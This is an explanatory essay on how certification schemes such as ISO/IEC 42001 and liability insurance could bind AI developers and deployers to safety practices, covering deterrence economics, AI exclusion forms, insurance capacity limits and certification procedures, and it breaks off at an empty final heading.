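# Certification and insurance as binding safety requirements for AI companies

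## What makes an outside requirement binding

A company can use certification or insurance to put its conduct under requirements that outsiders write, check and can withdraw. A certifier examines the company and states in writing that it meets a published standard. An insurer promises to pay for certain losses, on terms the company has to keep. When electricity was new, property insurers paid for the development of standards and certificates for electrical equipment (Trout, 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). In AI, the companies that might accept such requirements are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and deployers, which use or sell products built on a model, often one made by another company.

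A developer that publishes its own safety policy can also rewrite it. Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Cohere are among the companies with such policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these policies. Under such a commitment, the company responds in a specified way if a model reaches a capability threshold defined in advance. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of current AI governance arrangements, developers do revise these commitments unilaterally, and competition weakens them because a developer that lowers its standards gives its rivals a commercial reason to follow.

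The second developer sells a bank an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. If the developer stops paying outside specialists to attack each new version before release, its contract with the bank ends and its liability insurance lapses. It may care no more about safety than the first developer does, and it is still free to stop the testing, but unlike with the first developer, other people can impose consequences if it does.

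Outside enforcement matters most for mission-aligned commitments, which here means commitments to safety or public benefit that can cost the company money. One example is a commitment to hold back a profitable model if it fails a safety test. Nobody outside the company needs to enforce a statement of values on a website, because it costs nothing to keep.

### Certificates, audits and accreditation

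*Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines much of the vocabulary of certification. It defines certification as a third party's statement that a product, process or organization has fulfilled specified requirements. For example, a testing firm might confirm in writing that a company's chatbot meets a published data-security standard. A third party is independent of the company and has no interest in using what it examines. A bank that inspects its own supplier is therefore not a third party, and a consultant who works under the company's control counts as the company checking itself.

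In an audit, an auditor gathers information and judges it objectively against requirements set beforehand. The auditor might read a year of incident logs to see whether staff reviewed every serious incident within the promised two days. A company that fails the audit does not receive a certificate.

A certifier also needs accreditation, which is a higher body's finding that it is competent, impartial and consistent. For example, a national accreditation body might examine a firm's staff and methods before approving it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI. ISO does not certify companies, and its public guide, *Conformity assessment*, refers them to outside certifiers. On 1 January 2026, a new organization replaced two older ones as the single international authority on accreditation, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*,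 a page on that organization by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures.

Every certificate has a scope, the range of things it covers. If the scope is one chatbot, the certificate gives no assurance about the company's other products or its unreleased models.

According to ISO/IEC, the assurance a certificate gives does not "of itself" amount to a contractual or other legal guarantee. The certifier can only suspend the certificate, for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it. Any harsher consequence has to come from someone who relies on the certificate, such as a customer who will not buy without it, an insurer who makes it a term of the policy, or a legislature that writes it into law.

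### The terms of an insurance policy

Underwriting is an insurer's decision about whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what terms. An underwriter might study how often testers could trick a company's chatbot into revealing customer data, and then offer cover at twice the usual price. Underwriting is partly how insurers protect themselves, since the customers most eager to buy insurance tend to be those most likely to need it.

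The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, explains that a policy's conditions are the things the insured must do or keep true to be paid. For example, an insurer could cover an AI purchasing agent's mistakes only if a human approves every order above $10,000. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy regardless of what the insured does. General liability insurance covers all of a business's liabilities except those the contract specifically excludes, so an insurer that doesn't want to cover AI losses can add a clause excluding claims that arise from generative AI. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the limit is $10 million and a court awards the victims $60 million, the company has to pay the other $50 million.

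Insurance can also make companies less careful. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, a company might insure itself against its chatbot's wrong answers and then dismiss the staff who checked them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that the potential for moral hazard grows with the coverage limit. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and so has an interest in the market's growth. Insurers try to limit moral hazard with policy conditions, inspections, lower premiums for careful companies, and deductibles that leave part of the loss with the insured.

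How well certifiers and insurers can make a company take care depends on which precautions they can observe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) presents an economic model in which insurance leads companies to take proper care when the insurer can observe their precautions and tie premiums or the payment of claims to them. When the insurer can't, insurance may leave risks higher than they were without it. The paper gives the example of a nuclear plant, where an insurer can easily verify that a safety device is in place but may be unable to tell how well the utility trains its operators. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that the effect of insurance depends on observability in the same way when the law makes it compulsory. AI companies take both kinds of precaution. An outsider can test a filter that blocks dangerous requests, much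 as an insurer can check the safety device. How seriously engineers follow up a worrying result is much more like operator training, which an outsider may be unable to judge.

The last term is judgment-proofness. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award, and the part it cannot pay does nothing to deter it. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. To see the effect on safety spending, write x for the cost of care, a(x) for the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, H for the harm and A for the company's assets. The best level of care for society as a whole minimizes

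x + a(x)H

while a company that is liable for any harm it causes, but owns less than H, minimizes

x + a(x)A.

Suppose an AI company has $5 billion and could cause an accident that does $20 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $100 million and cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point saves the public an expected $200 million. It saves the company only $50 million, because the company can't lose more than it has, so a company that considers only its own expected losses won't take the precaution. The distortion is smaller where companies are liable only for negligence, because a company can then avoid liability entirely by taking proper care.

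A company whose liabilities could exceed its assets has little reason to insure against them in full. If a person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would go towards losses he would never have paid himself. Trout expects that a large enough catastrophe or a collapse in investor confidence would leave frontier developers unable to pay for all the harm they caused, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

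### Five questions for any instrument

A standard, a policy condition and a statute look very different on paper. The same five questions apply to each.

1. Who writes the content? The owner of a certification scheme can be a government authority, a trade association or the certifier itself, and each has its own reasons for making the requirements strict or easy. The wording matters as well as the author. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observed that promises to be "creative, noble, or steadfast in crisis" are hard or impossible to enforce, and that people either leave them out of contracts or enforce them only against flagrant violations. A promise to take safety seriously belongs with these. A promise to test every new version before release does not.

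2. Who checks? A checker who depends on the company for income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Insurance has its own version of the problem in the captive, an insurance company that a firm sets up to insure itself. The checker also needs to see enough. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible.

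3. What does the company lose on failure? It may lose a certificate, a customer, its insurance or the legal right to sell. The timing differs. A customer can leave on the day it learns of a breach, whereas an insurer that does no monitoring may discover a broken condition only when a claim arrives, and a company that never has an accident never pays for the breach.

4. How cheaply can the company leave? ISO/IEC lists the client's own request among the grounds for suspending or withdrawing a certificate, so a company that dislikes a requirement can usually hand the certificate back. The cost of doing so depends on who was relying on it. An insurance policy runs out at the end of its term, and the company can then look for an insurer with easier conditions, or go without.

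5. Does the content reach the risks that the mission is about? A certifier can apply a strict standard honestly to something of little importance. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour by those systems, theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, since a model can do harm without ever being released to customers. Time is a further difficulty here: AI systems change so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

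### A simple test

The first four answers can go into a single inequality. Let C be what the company gains by dropping a practice, p the chance that someone finds the breach and acts on it, and L the loss that then follows. A company keeps a practice that it would rather drop when

C < p × L.

The reasoning comes from the economics of law enforcement. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. Stigler approximated the deterrent as the probability of punishment times its size, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as a $100 fine that is certain to be imposed. With certificates and insurance policies, the enforcers are auditors, customers and insurers instead of police and courts.

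In a hypothetical case, a developer would save $20 million by ending its outside testing, but would lose $50 million in contracts and insurance cover if its customers and insurer found out and acted. If the probability of that, p, is 0.3, the expected loss is $15 million, which is less than the saving, so the requirement does not bind. If p is 0.5, the expected loss is $25 million and the requirement binds. The expected loss equals the saving at p = 0.4. In this example, better checking makes the requirement binding without any change to the wording of the contract or the policy.

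In practice, p may deserve more attention than L, although in theory raising either would work equally well. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment does, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained this. L is also limited, because a company cannot lose more than it has.

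*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that safety spending is a cost that rivals can undercut. C, the gain from dropping a practice, may therefore grow as competitors drop it. If C rises from $20 million to $30 million, the requirement in the example stops binding even at p = 0.5.

The inequality describes a company that breaks a requirement while appearing to keep it, but a company may also be able to leave openly. If handing back the certificate and declining to renew the policy would cost the developer only $10 million in lost business, it will do that and save its $20 million, however good the auditors are. A requirement therefore holds only if C is smaller than both p × L and the cost of leaving.

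The test leaves out a good deal, including reputation. People who never signed a contract with the company may think worse of it, and although an analyst could in principle add this to L, any figure would be a guess. Staff may resign or refuse to ship an untested model. Directors may also keep a practice out of conviction, so a practice that fails the test can still survive. Companies can also underestimate the risk. Trout notes that young organizations tend to neglect unlikely disasters, and a management that puts p at 0.1 when the true figure is 0.5 will drop a practice that it should have kept under the test.

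## Why AI companies want certificates and insurance, and how much cover they can buy

A certifier's or insurer's requirements have force only if the company can get the certificate or policy and needs to keep it. Oil shipping shows how strong that need can be. Nearly all major oil terminals turn away ships that lack insurance against spills, collisions and damage to the port. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and shipowners stopped taking the cargo because they could not have unloaded it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses the case to show how far an industry can depend on insurance. But shipowners depended on it because the terminals required it, and they would have much less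 to fear from losing cover if their ships could dock uninsured.

### Who asks for proof

Business customers give AI companies a reason to buy insurance. CSIS says these customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove that they have the relevant insurance, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* suggests that companies put insurance requirements into their contracts with AI vendors. For example, a start-up that sells hospitals an AI agent for booking appointments might have to show a policy with a $5 million limit before a hospital will sign. The start-up's insurer can ask for testing in return for that policy.

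Customers have less power over frontier developers, whose models are harder to replace than the hospital's booking agent. According to CSIS, large companies routinely accept liability terms from these developers that they would refuse from any other kind of vendor, because only a handful of developers sell such models and the practical alternative is to do without.

Insurers may also ask for certificates. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) lists third-party certification and mandatory audits of models among the terms an insurer could put into a policy. The report was written for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. Existing certificates don't yet give insurers much to rely on. In a page on Japan in the same report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine notes that measures of how well a company governs its AI, such as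 ISO 42001, are still evolving, and that there is no established system for certifying AI itself.

The same report includes a February 2025 survey by the Geneva Association of 600 people who make or influence their company's insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% said they needed cover against generative AI risks, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. But among firms with up to 20 employees, fewer than 40% would pay the extra 10%. Cybersecurity was the risk that respondents most often wanted to insure, followed by liability to customers and suppliers.

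These figures probably overstate how much cover companies would buy. The survey included only companies that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years, which excluded those with the least interest. Respondents also did not have to pay the prices they named, and Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution. More than 60% of firms with over 50 employees believed that their current policies already covered generative AI. The respondents were also buyers at ordinary businesses that use AI, so their answers are weak evidence of demand from the handful of frontier developers.

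Investors are another possible source of demand. Even a small policy can reassure them, because it shows that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to bet money on it. According to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, insurers sell specialty policies to the major AI companies partly for this reason. Before offering one, insurers often run simulations to see how likely the model is to make errors.

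Directors and executives have a more personal reason to want insurance, since they can be sued over decisions they made for the company. Directors' and officers' (D&O) cover protects them in such lawsuits. A National Law Review guide for policyholders warns that weak board oversight of AI, or misleading claims about what a company's AI can do, may lead to such lawsuits. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that D&O cover could help enforce a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the executives. That would give executives a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to prefer that staff not report it.

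### Silent cover

Most companies that have insurance for AI losses have it by accident, because their policies neither name AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way.

Whether a policy that is silent on AI pays out can depend on terms written with people in mind. General liability insurance pays for injuries that result from an "occurrence", meaning an accident, and an insurer may dispute whether harm from an AI system counts as one. Errors and omissions insurance pays for mistakes in professional work. If an accountant passes on a chatbot's wrong answer, the insurer might argue that copying an answer is not a professional service.

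Silent cover also comes with few requirements about AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and found that underwriters collected little data on how their customers used AI. CSIS also cites the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. An insurer that never asks about a company's chatbot cannot require the company to test it. If Aon's estimate is right, most insured AI risk falls under such policies, and insurers have so far used little of their potential influence.

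### The exclusion forms

American insurers are now preparing to end silent cover. Many of them use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that has no connection with the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001. Its exclusions for generative AI came into use in January 2026. They are optional, and an insurer can attach them to a general liability policy. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's own description of the three forms:

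- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products a business has sold and work it has completed.

Suppose a garden centre's chatbot tells a customer to mix two chemicals that give off a poisonous gas, and also accuses a competitor of fraud. The insurer pays neither claim under CG 40 47, and only the injured customer's claim under CG 40 48. CG 35 08 would matter more to a toymaker whose talking doll runs on generative AI.

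Insurers generally file such forms with state regulators before they use them. A review cited by Bloomberg Law found that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April 2026 report by the news site The Information, which found that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests.

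A filing lets an insurer exclude AI but does not show that it has done so. AIG, one of the largest insurers to file, has said it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically and has no current plans to use the exclusion. The Bloomberg Law article describes the rollout so far as limited, but Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler she expects the filings to lead to adoption soon. Many businesses therefore probably still have silent cover, but could lose it when they next renew.

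Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a shop could lose cover for a customer's slip on a wet floor if the customer merely alleged that AI software had scheduled the cleaning. Small differences in wording also matter, because an exclusion of claims "arising out of" AI output is broader than an exclusion of claims "for" a particular loss.

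Verisk told the Wall Street Journal that it was considering further optional exclusions, including one for agentic AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes AI exclusions. In a letter to leading insurers, the head of its brokerage arm called them a "backward step", and the firm said it would recommend that clients look elsewhere if their insurer imposed one. Marsh's opposition is unsurprising because it negotiates on behalf of buyers, but insurers that expect to lose customers over the exclusions may well decide not to use them.

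CSIS presents a table adapted from Aon as a picture of insurers' retreat from AI, but the table is weak evidence of one. It covers 14 kinds of AI loss under eight types of insurance and, by CSIS's count, marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Aon's original dates from 2023, before the new forms existed, and many of the combinations were never likely to be insured. For example, employment insurance does not pay for a product recall, whether or not AI caused it.

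CSIS describes the insurers as regulating by withdrawal. An exclusion doesn't reward care, but it may help indirectly. A business that loses its silent cover and still needs insurance has to buy a policy written for AI, and the insurer selling it is much more likely to ask questions and set conditions.

### What an AI policy pays for

Policies written for AI have low limits. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. CSIS puts the highest limits in the specialty market at $25 million to $50 million per insured. It lists Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) among the early companies in that market. AIUC also runs a certification scheme for AI agents.

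The policies cover different risks. Munich Re's experts examine a model and base the price on its error rate, and the policy can pay for the customer's own losses even if nobody sues. Armilla's policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, cover legal costs and damages when a model performs worse than expected, including when it produces made-up information. An addition to AXA XL's cyber insurance covers companies that develop their own generative AI, for example if someone tampers with their training data, but it may not cover a business that only uses ChatGPT.

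Policy definitions can narrow cover considerably. Some policies cover a model only if the customer declared it in advance and is using it for the declared purpose. A retailer that insured a customer service model and later let it negotiate with suppliers might have no cover for the negotiations. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Read strictly, such an exclusion could rule out cover for most large language models, since Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

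Munich Re's $50 million limit would still be enough for many deployers. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars in a case over its chatbot's false statements, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used AI to impersonate its executives. But Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, 30 times Munich Re's limit.

### The largest developers

OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the policy, so the figure is less certain than a published limit. Cover of $300 million would be a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in one case.

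Capacity is insurers' term for the total amount they are collectively willing to risk on one kind of loss. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said the industry does not yet have enough capacity for frontier developers. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would be willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. Insurers who specialize in AI put those companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers benefit when customers worry, so their estimates may be too high, but the available cover would still fall short even if the estimates were ten times too high.

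Anthropic described the same problem in the prospectus for its stock market listing. According to a National Law Review article on the filing, the company warned that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. It added that its existing insurance might not be enough for claims over misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour, or their use in high-risk settings, and that it might be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms or at all. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance and that its insurance had not fully paid for the copyright settlement.

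Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so these warnings are not forecasts. But the warnings agree with what Aon and Testudo report from the insurance side of the market. The settlement is stronger evidence than a warning because it is a loss that has already exceeded Anthropic's insurance.

The missing insurance did not stop investors from buying the shares. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes the initial public offering as the largest on record. The shares sold for $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50, about a third higher. The uninsured risk may have lowered the offering price somewhat, though nobody can observe that effect directly. But investors evidently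 did not require full insurance, so a public listing seems to put less pressure on a frontier developer to insure itself than one might have expected.

Investors may also have reasoned that Anthropic could pay most claims itself. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, more than 80 times the copyright settlement. But it has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and nearly $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months. A $100 billion claim would therefore threaten the company in a way that a $1 billion claim would not.

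### Captives and contracts

A company that cannot buy enough insurance can insure itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns. Suppose a developer puts $2 billion into a captive and pays it a yearly premium. If a court then orders the developer to pay $1 billion, the captive pays, but the developer and its captive together are $1 billion poorer, as they would have been without the arrangement. CSIS calls this a "balance sheet partition". OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, and Microsoft, Meta and Google already use them for some of their cyber and platform risks.

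A captive may still be useful, because it sets money aside for claims before anyone is harmed. It can also pass part of its risk to an outside reinsurer, who could then set conditions for that part. For the rest, the company would write and enforce its own conditions, which is hardly different from a voluntary pledge.

Developers also use contracts to leave losses with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months, and other developers have comparable terms. If a lender pays OpenAI $200,000 a year for a model whose errors cost the lender $5 million, it can recover at most $200,000 and has to find the other $4.8 million elsewhere.

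Copyright and other intellectual property claims are an exception, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against them. Sellers notes that Anthropic's prospectus discloses indemnities with no cap, so developers still bear some of their customers' losses. The caps bind only the customers who agreed to them, so members of the public can still sue. For example, the parents of a 16-year-old have sued OpenAI over his death by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

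These contracts make insurance more important to deployers. The lender in the example could lose $4.8 million that it cannot recover from the developer, so it has good reason to buy a policy and accept the insurer's conditions. Those conditions apply to the lender, which has limited control over the model. It can have staff review the model's decisions or restrict how the model is used, but it cannot retrain the model. The developer could retrain it, but the lender's insurer has no contract with the developer.

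### The insurability test

The insurance industry often uses nine criteria to judge whether private insurers can cover a new kind of risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published them in 1982, and Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurers need | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, at a rate that insurers can identify | Without systematic validation, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
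| Maximum possible loss | Insurers could survive the worst case | Faulty code or a failure in health care or finance could do damage across an economy |
| Average loss | The typical loss is moderate | Fines and misinformation can make single incidents very expensive |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate and to spread among customers | Past data are scarce, though more should accumulate in the medium term |
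| Information asymmetry | Customers know little that insurers don't | Insurers struggle to check AI systems and how companies manage them |
| Adequate premiums | Premiums pay for the losses and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small businesses most |
| Acceptable limits | Limits are high enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Policymakers may object to cover for harmful or biased content |
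| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and makes liability clear | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

In their summary of the report, Jia and colleagues single out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. CSIS lists loss frequency instead of average loss in one place, but gives the same three elsewhere. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are matters of judgment.

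The problem of the maximum loss comes from many businesses relying on the same few models. Suppose that insurers sell 10,000 deployers a policy with a $10 million limit, and that each deployer has a 1% chance of a full loss in any year. On average there are 100 claims a year, which cost $1 billion. If the deployers' losses are independent of each other, the number of claims has a standard deviation of

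√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10,

so the insurers will almost never see more than about 130 claims, or $1.3 billion. Now suppose that all 10,000 deployers use the same model, and that the only danger is a defect that harms all of them at once. The average cost is still $1 billion a year, but it now consists of 99 years without a claim and one year with $100 billion of claims. The premiums that pay for the first case would be nowhere near enough in the second unless the insurers had about $100 billion in reserve. Real losses lie somewhere in between, and insurers don't know where.

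Average losses are hard to estimate because the losses in past cases vary so widely. Anthropic's settlement was about six orders of magnitude larger than the loss in the Air Canada case, so an insurer who sets a premium from a handful of such cases is largely guessing.

Of the three problems, certificates and audits could help most with information asymmetry, which CSIS considers the most fundamental. If underwriters could trust a certifier's account of how a company tests its AI, they could charge careful companies less and turn away reckless ones. This would not solve the problem of the maximum loss, because a carefully audited model can still have an undetected defect that harms 10,000 customers at once. CSIS proposes that the federal government cover such losses above a certain amount.

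### Whether the shortage will last

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey say they think the fears about insurability are exaggerated. They point out that several kinds of existing insurance already cover AI liability without mentioning AI. They predict that policies written for AI will grow as cyber insurance did, which also began with small amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also argue that lawyers and courts should consider each kind of liability separately. If a warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm, an insurer can treat the claim much like any other bodily injury, even if nobody knows how to insure a developer against copyright claims.

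This is a good argument about deployers, because many of their losses resemble ones that insurers have handled for decades, and competition gives some insurers a reason to cover what others exclude. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. The argument is weaker on silent cover, which insurers in 49 states have filed to remove. Insurers have made only limited use of those exclusions so far, which supports Abraham and Sharkey's argument, but widespread use at the next renewals would count against it.

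The comparison with cyber insurance is less encouraging for the largest developers. CSIS says cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. The consulting firm Deloitte has predicted that the worldwide market for AI insurance could be $4.7 billion by 2032. That total, for every AI developer and deployer in the world, is about three times Anthropic's copyright settlement. The market could grow much faster than Deloitte expects and still be unable to cover a catastrophe at a single frontier developer.

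Abraham and Sharkey could be right that cover will become plentiful, but insurers might still impose few demanding conditions on AI companies. According to CSIS, cyber insurance grew without developing ways to verify customers' security. Such checks would have let underwriters control the risk as well as price it.

### The cost of losing cover

Losing a policy can be serious for a deployer. A logistics company with $60 million in assets might use an AI agent to order supplies, and in a bad year the agent could cause a $50 million loss. Without insurance, that loss would nearly ruin the company. If its insurer requires a human to approve large orders, at a cost of $200,000 a year in staff time, the company will very probably comply. Its customers may also insist on seeing the policy.

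A frontier developer has much less to lose from going without insurance. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. A policy the size of the one reported for OpenAI would pay Anthropic at most two days' revenue, and Munich Re's $50 million would be about six and a half hours' worth. If an insurer required a safety measure that cost more than the policy's limit, such as holding back a profitable model for several months, the company would be better off financially without the policy. It might still keep the policy to reassure customers or regulators, or because its directors could not get D&O cover without it.

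## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the best-known certificate an AI company can obtain. CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls it "AI's first global trust mark". A joint committee of ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023. It covers a company's AI management system, which is the set of policies, objectives and processes for governing its AI. The certificate shows that an outside auditor found such a system in place, but not that the company's models are accurate, unbiased or hard to misuse.

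### How a company gets certified

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and a chatbot that answers tax questions. To be certified, it must meet the rules in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an Indian edition with the same text as the international standard.

The company itself first sets the scope of the certification, and it can choose to certify only the hiring tool. The "top management" with duties under the standard is then whoever runs that part of the business.

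Top management next writes an AI policy. The policy must suit the company's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and commit the company to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving its management system. The company decides the rest of the content.

The company then sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. For the hiring tool, it might decide that the tool must recommend equally qualified men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other. The company estimates how likely each risk is and how badly it could affect the company, individuals and society, and compares the results with its criteria. It must also assess how the tool could affect people, including through foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using it to decide which existing staff to dismiss.

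Controls are the measures that keep risks within the criteria. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them, including event logs, a process for reporting concerns and a plan for telling users about incidents. The company compares its own controls with the list and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it included or left out each one. It can leave out a control if its own risk assessment found no need for it. Many of the controls are also open-ended. For example, one requires the company to define and document how it verifies that its AI works, but lets the company choose the tests and when to run them.

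Finally, management approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains. The company also has to complete an internal audit and a management review before the certifier's audit, according to *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a guide from DNV, a large certification body.

The certifier's audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. In stage 2, they check whether staff do what the documents describe, for instance by asking for the hiring tool's last four test reports. The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return for a surveillance audit in each of the first two, and the company needs a recertification audit in the third to keep its certificate.

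### Nonconformity, suspension and withdrawal

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement of either the standard or the company's own documents. If the company's plan requires a bias test every quarter and staff skip two of them, that is a nonconformity, even though the standard doesn't require quarterly tests. The company then has to correct the problem, find the cause, look for similar failures elsewhere and keep a record of what it did.

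A company that corrects its nonconformities can normally keep its certificate. If it leaves a serious one uncorrected, the certifier can suspend the certificate, which makes it temporarily invalid, or reduce its scope, for example by removing one product. The certifier can also withdraw the certificate, which cancels it.

### Who checks the auditors

National accreditation bodies approve the certifiers. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic and IBM. In January 2026 the United Kingdom's accreditation service approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution (BSI).

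Certifiers of all management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025 ISO and the IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which applies only to certifiers of AI management systems. ISO (2025) says the new standard is needed because auditors need specialized knowledge to judge how a company handles matters such as data quality and transparency. BSI (2025) adds that this is a new certification market. The standard's contents list (ISO, 2025) includes conflicts of interest, technical competence, surveillance, and an annex of binding rules on audit time. These rules should make it harder for certifiers to win customers by offering quick, superficial audits.

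ISO/IEC 42006 does not change what an AI company must do to be certified, and the company still chooses and pays its certifier. Anthropic received its first certificate six months before these rules existed.

### Which companies hold it, and for what

Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it was one of the first frontier developers to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The announcement refers to "our AI management system" without listing the products or models in scope, but it directs readers to a copy of the certificate.

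OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives a broad scope, covering the company's "consumer and business AI products and models". Customers may still find it hard to check whether an individual product is covered, because the table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) showing which products each audit programme covers has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

Other companies list particular products:

- Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*.
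- Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. In a separate announcement, Microsoft adds Security Copilot and the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry, including OpenAI's.
- IBM's certificate covers its Granite language models, as Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, report.
- Amazon Web Services has certified parts of its AI operations, according to CEPA.

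Product lists suit business customers, who want to know about the products they buy. Google's list includes no unreleased models, and OpenAI's broader wording does not make clear whether "models" includes unreleased ones.

Gauthier and Leist, who work for IBM, write that the company completed the process in under three months with no nonconformities, which they present as a sign of mature governance. That may be right, but the result could also mean that a well-organized company can meet the standard without changing much. Companies can also prepare for the audit. DNV, for example, suggests that they consider having their certifier look for nonconformities so that they can correct them before the official process starts.

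### What the certificate does and does not require

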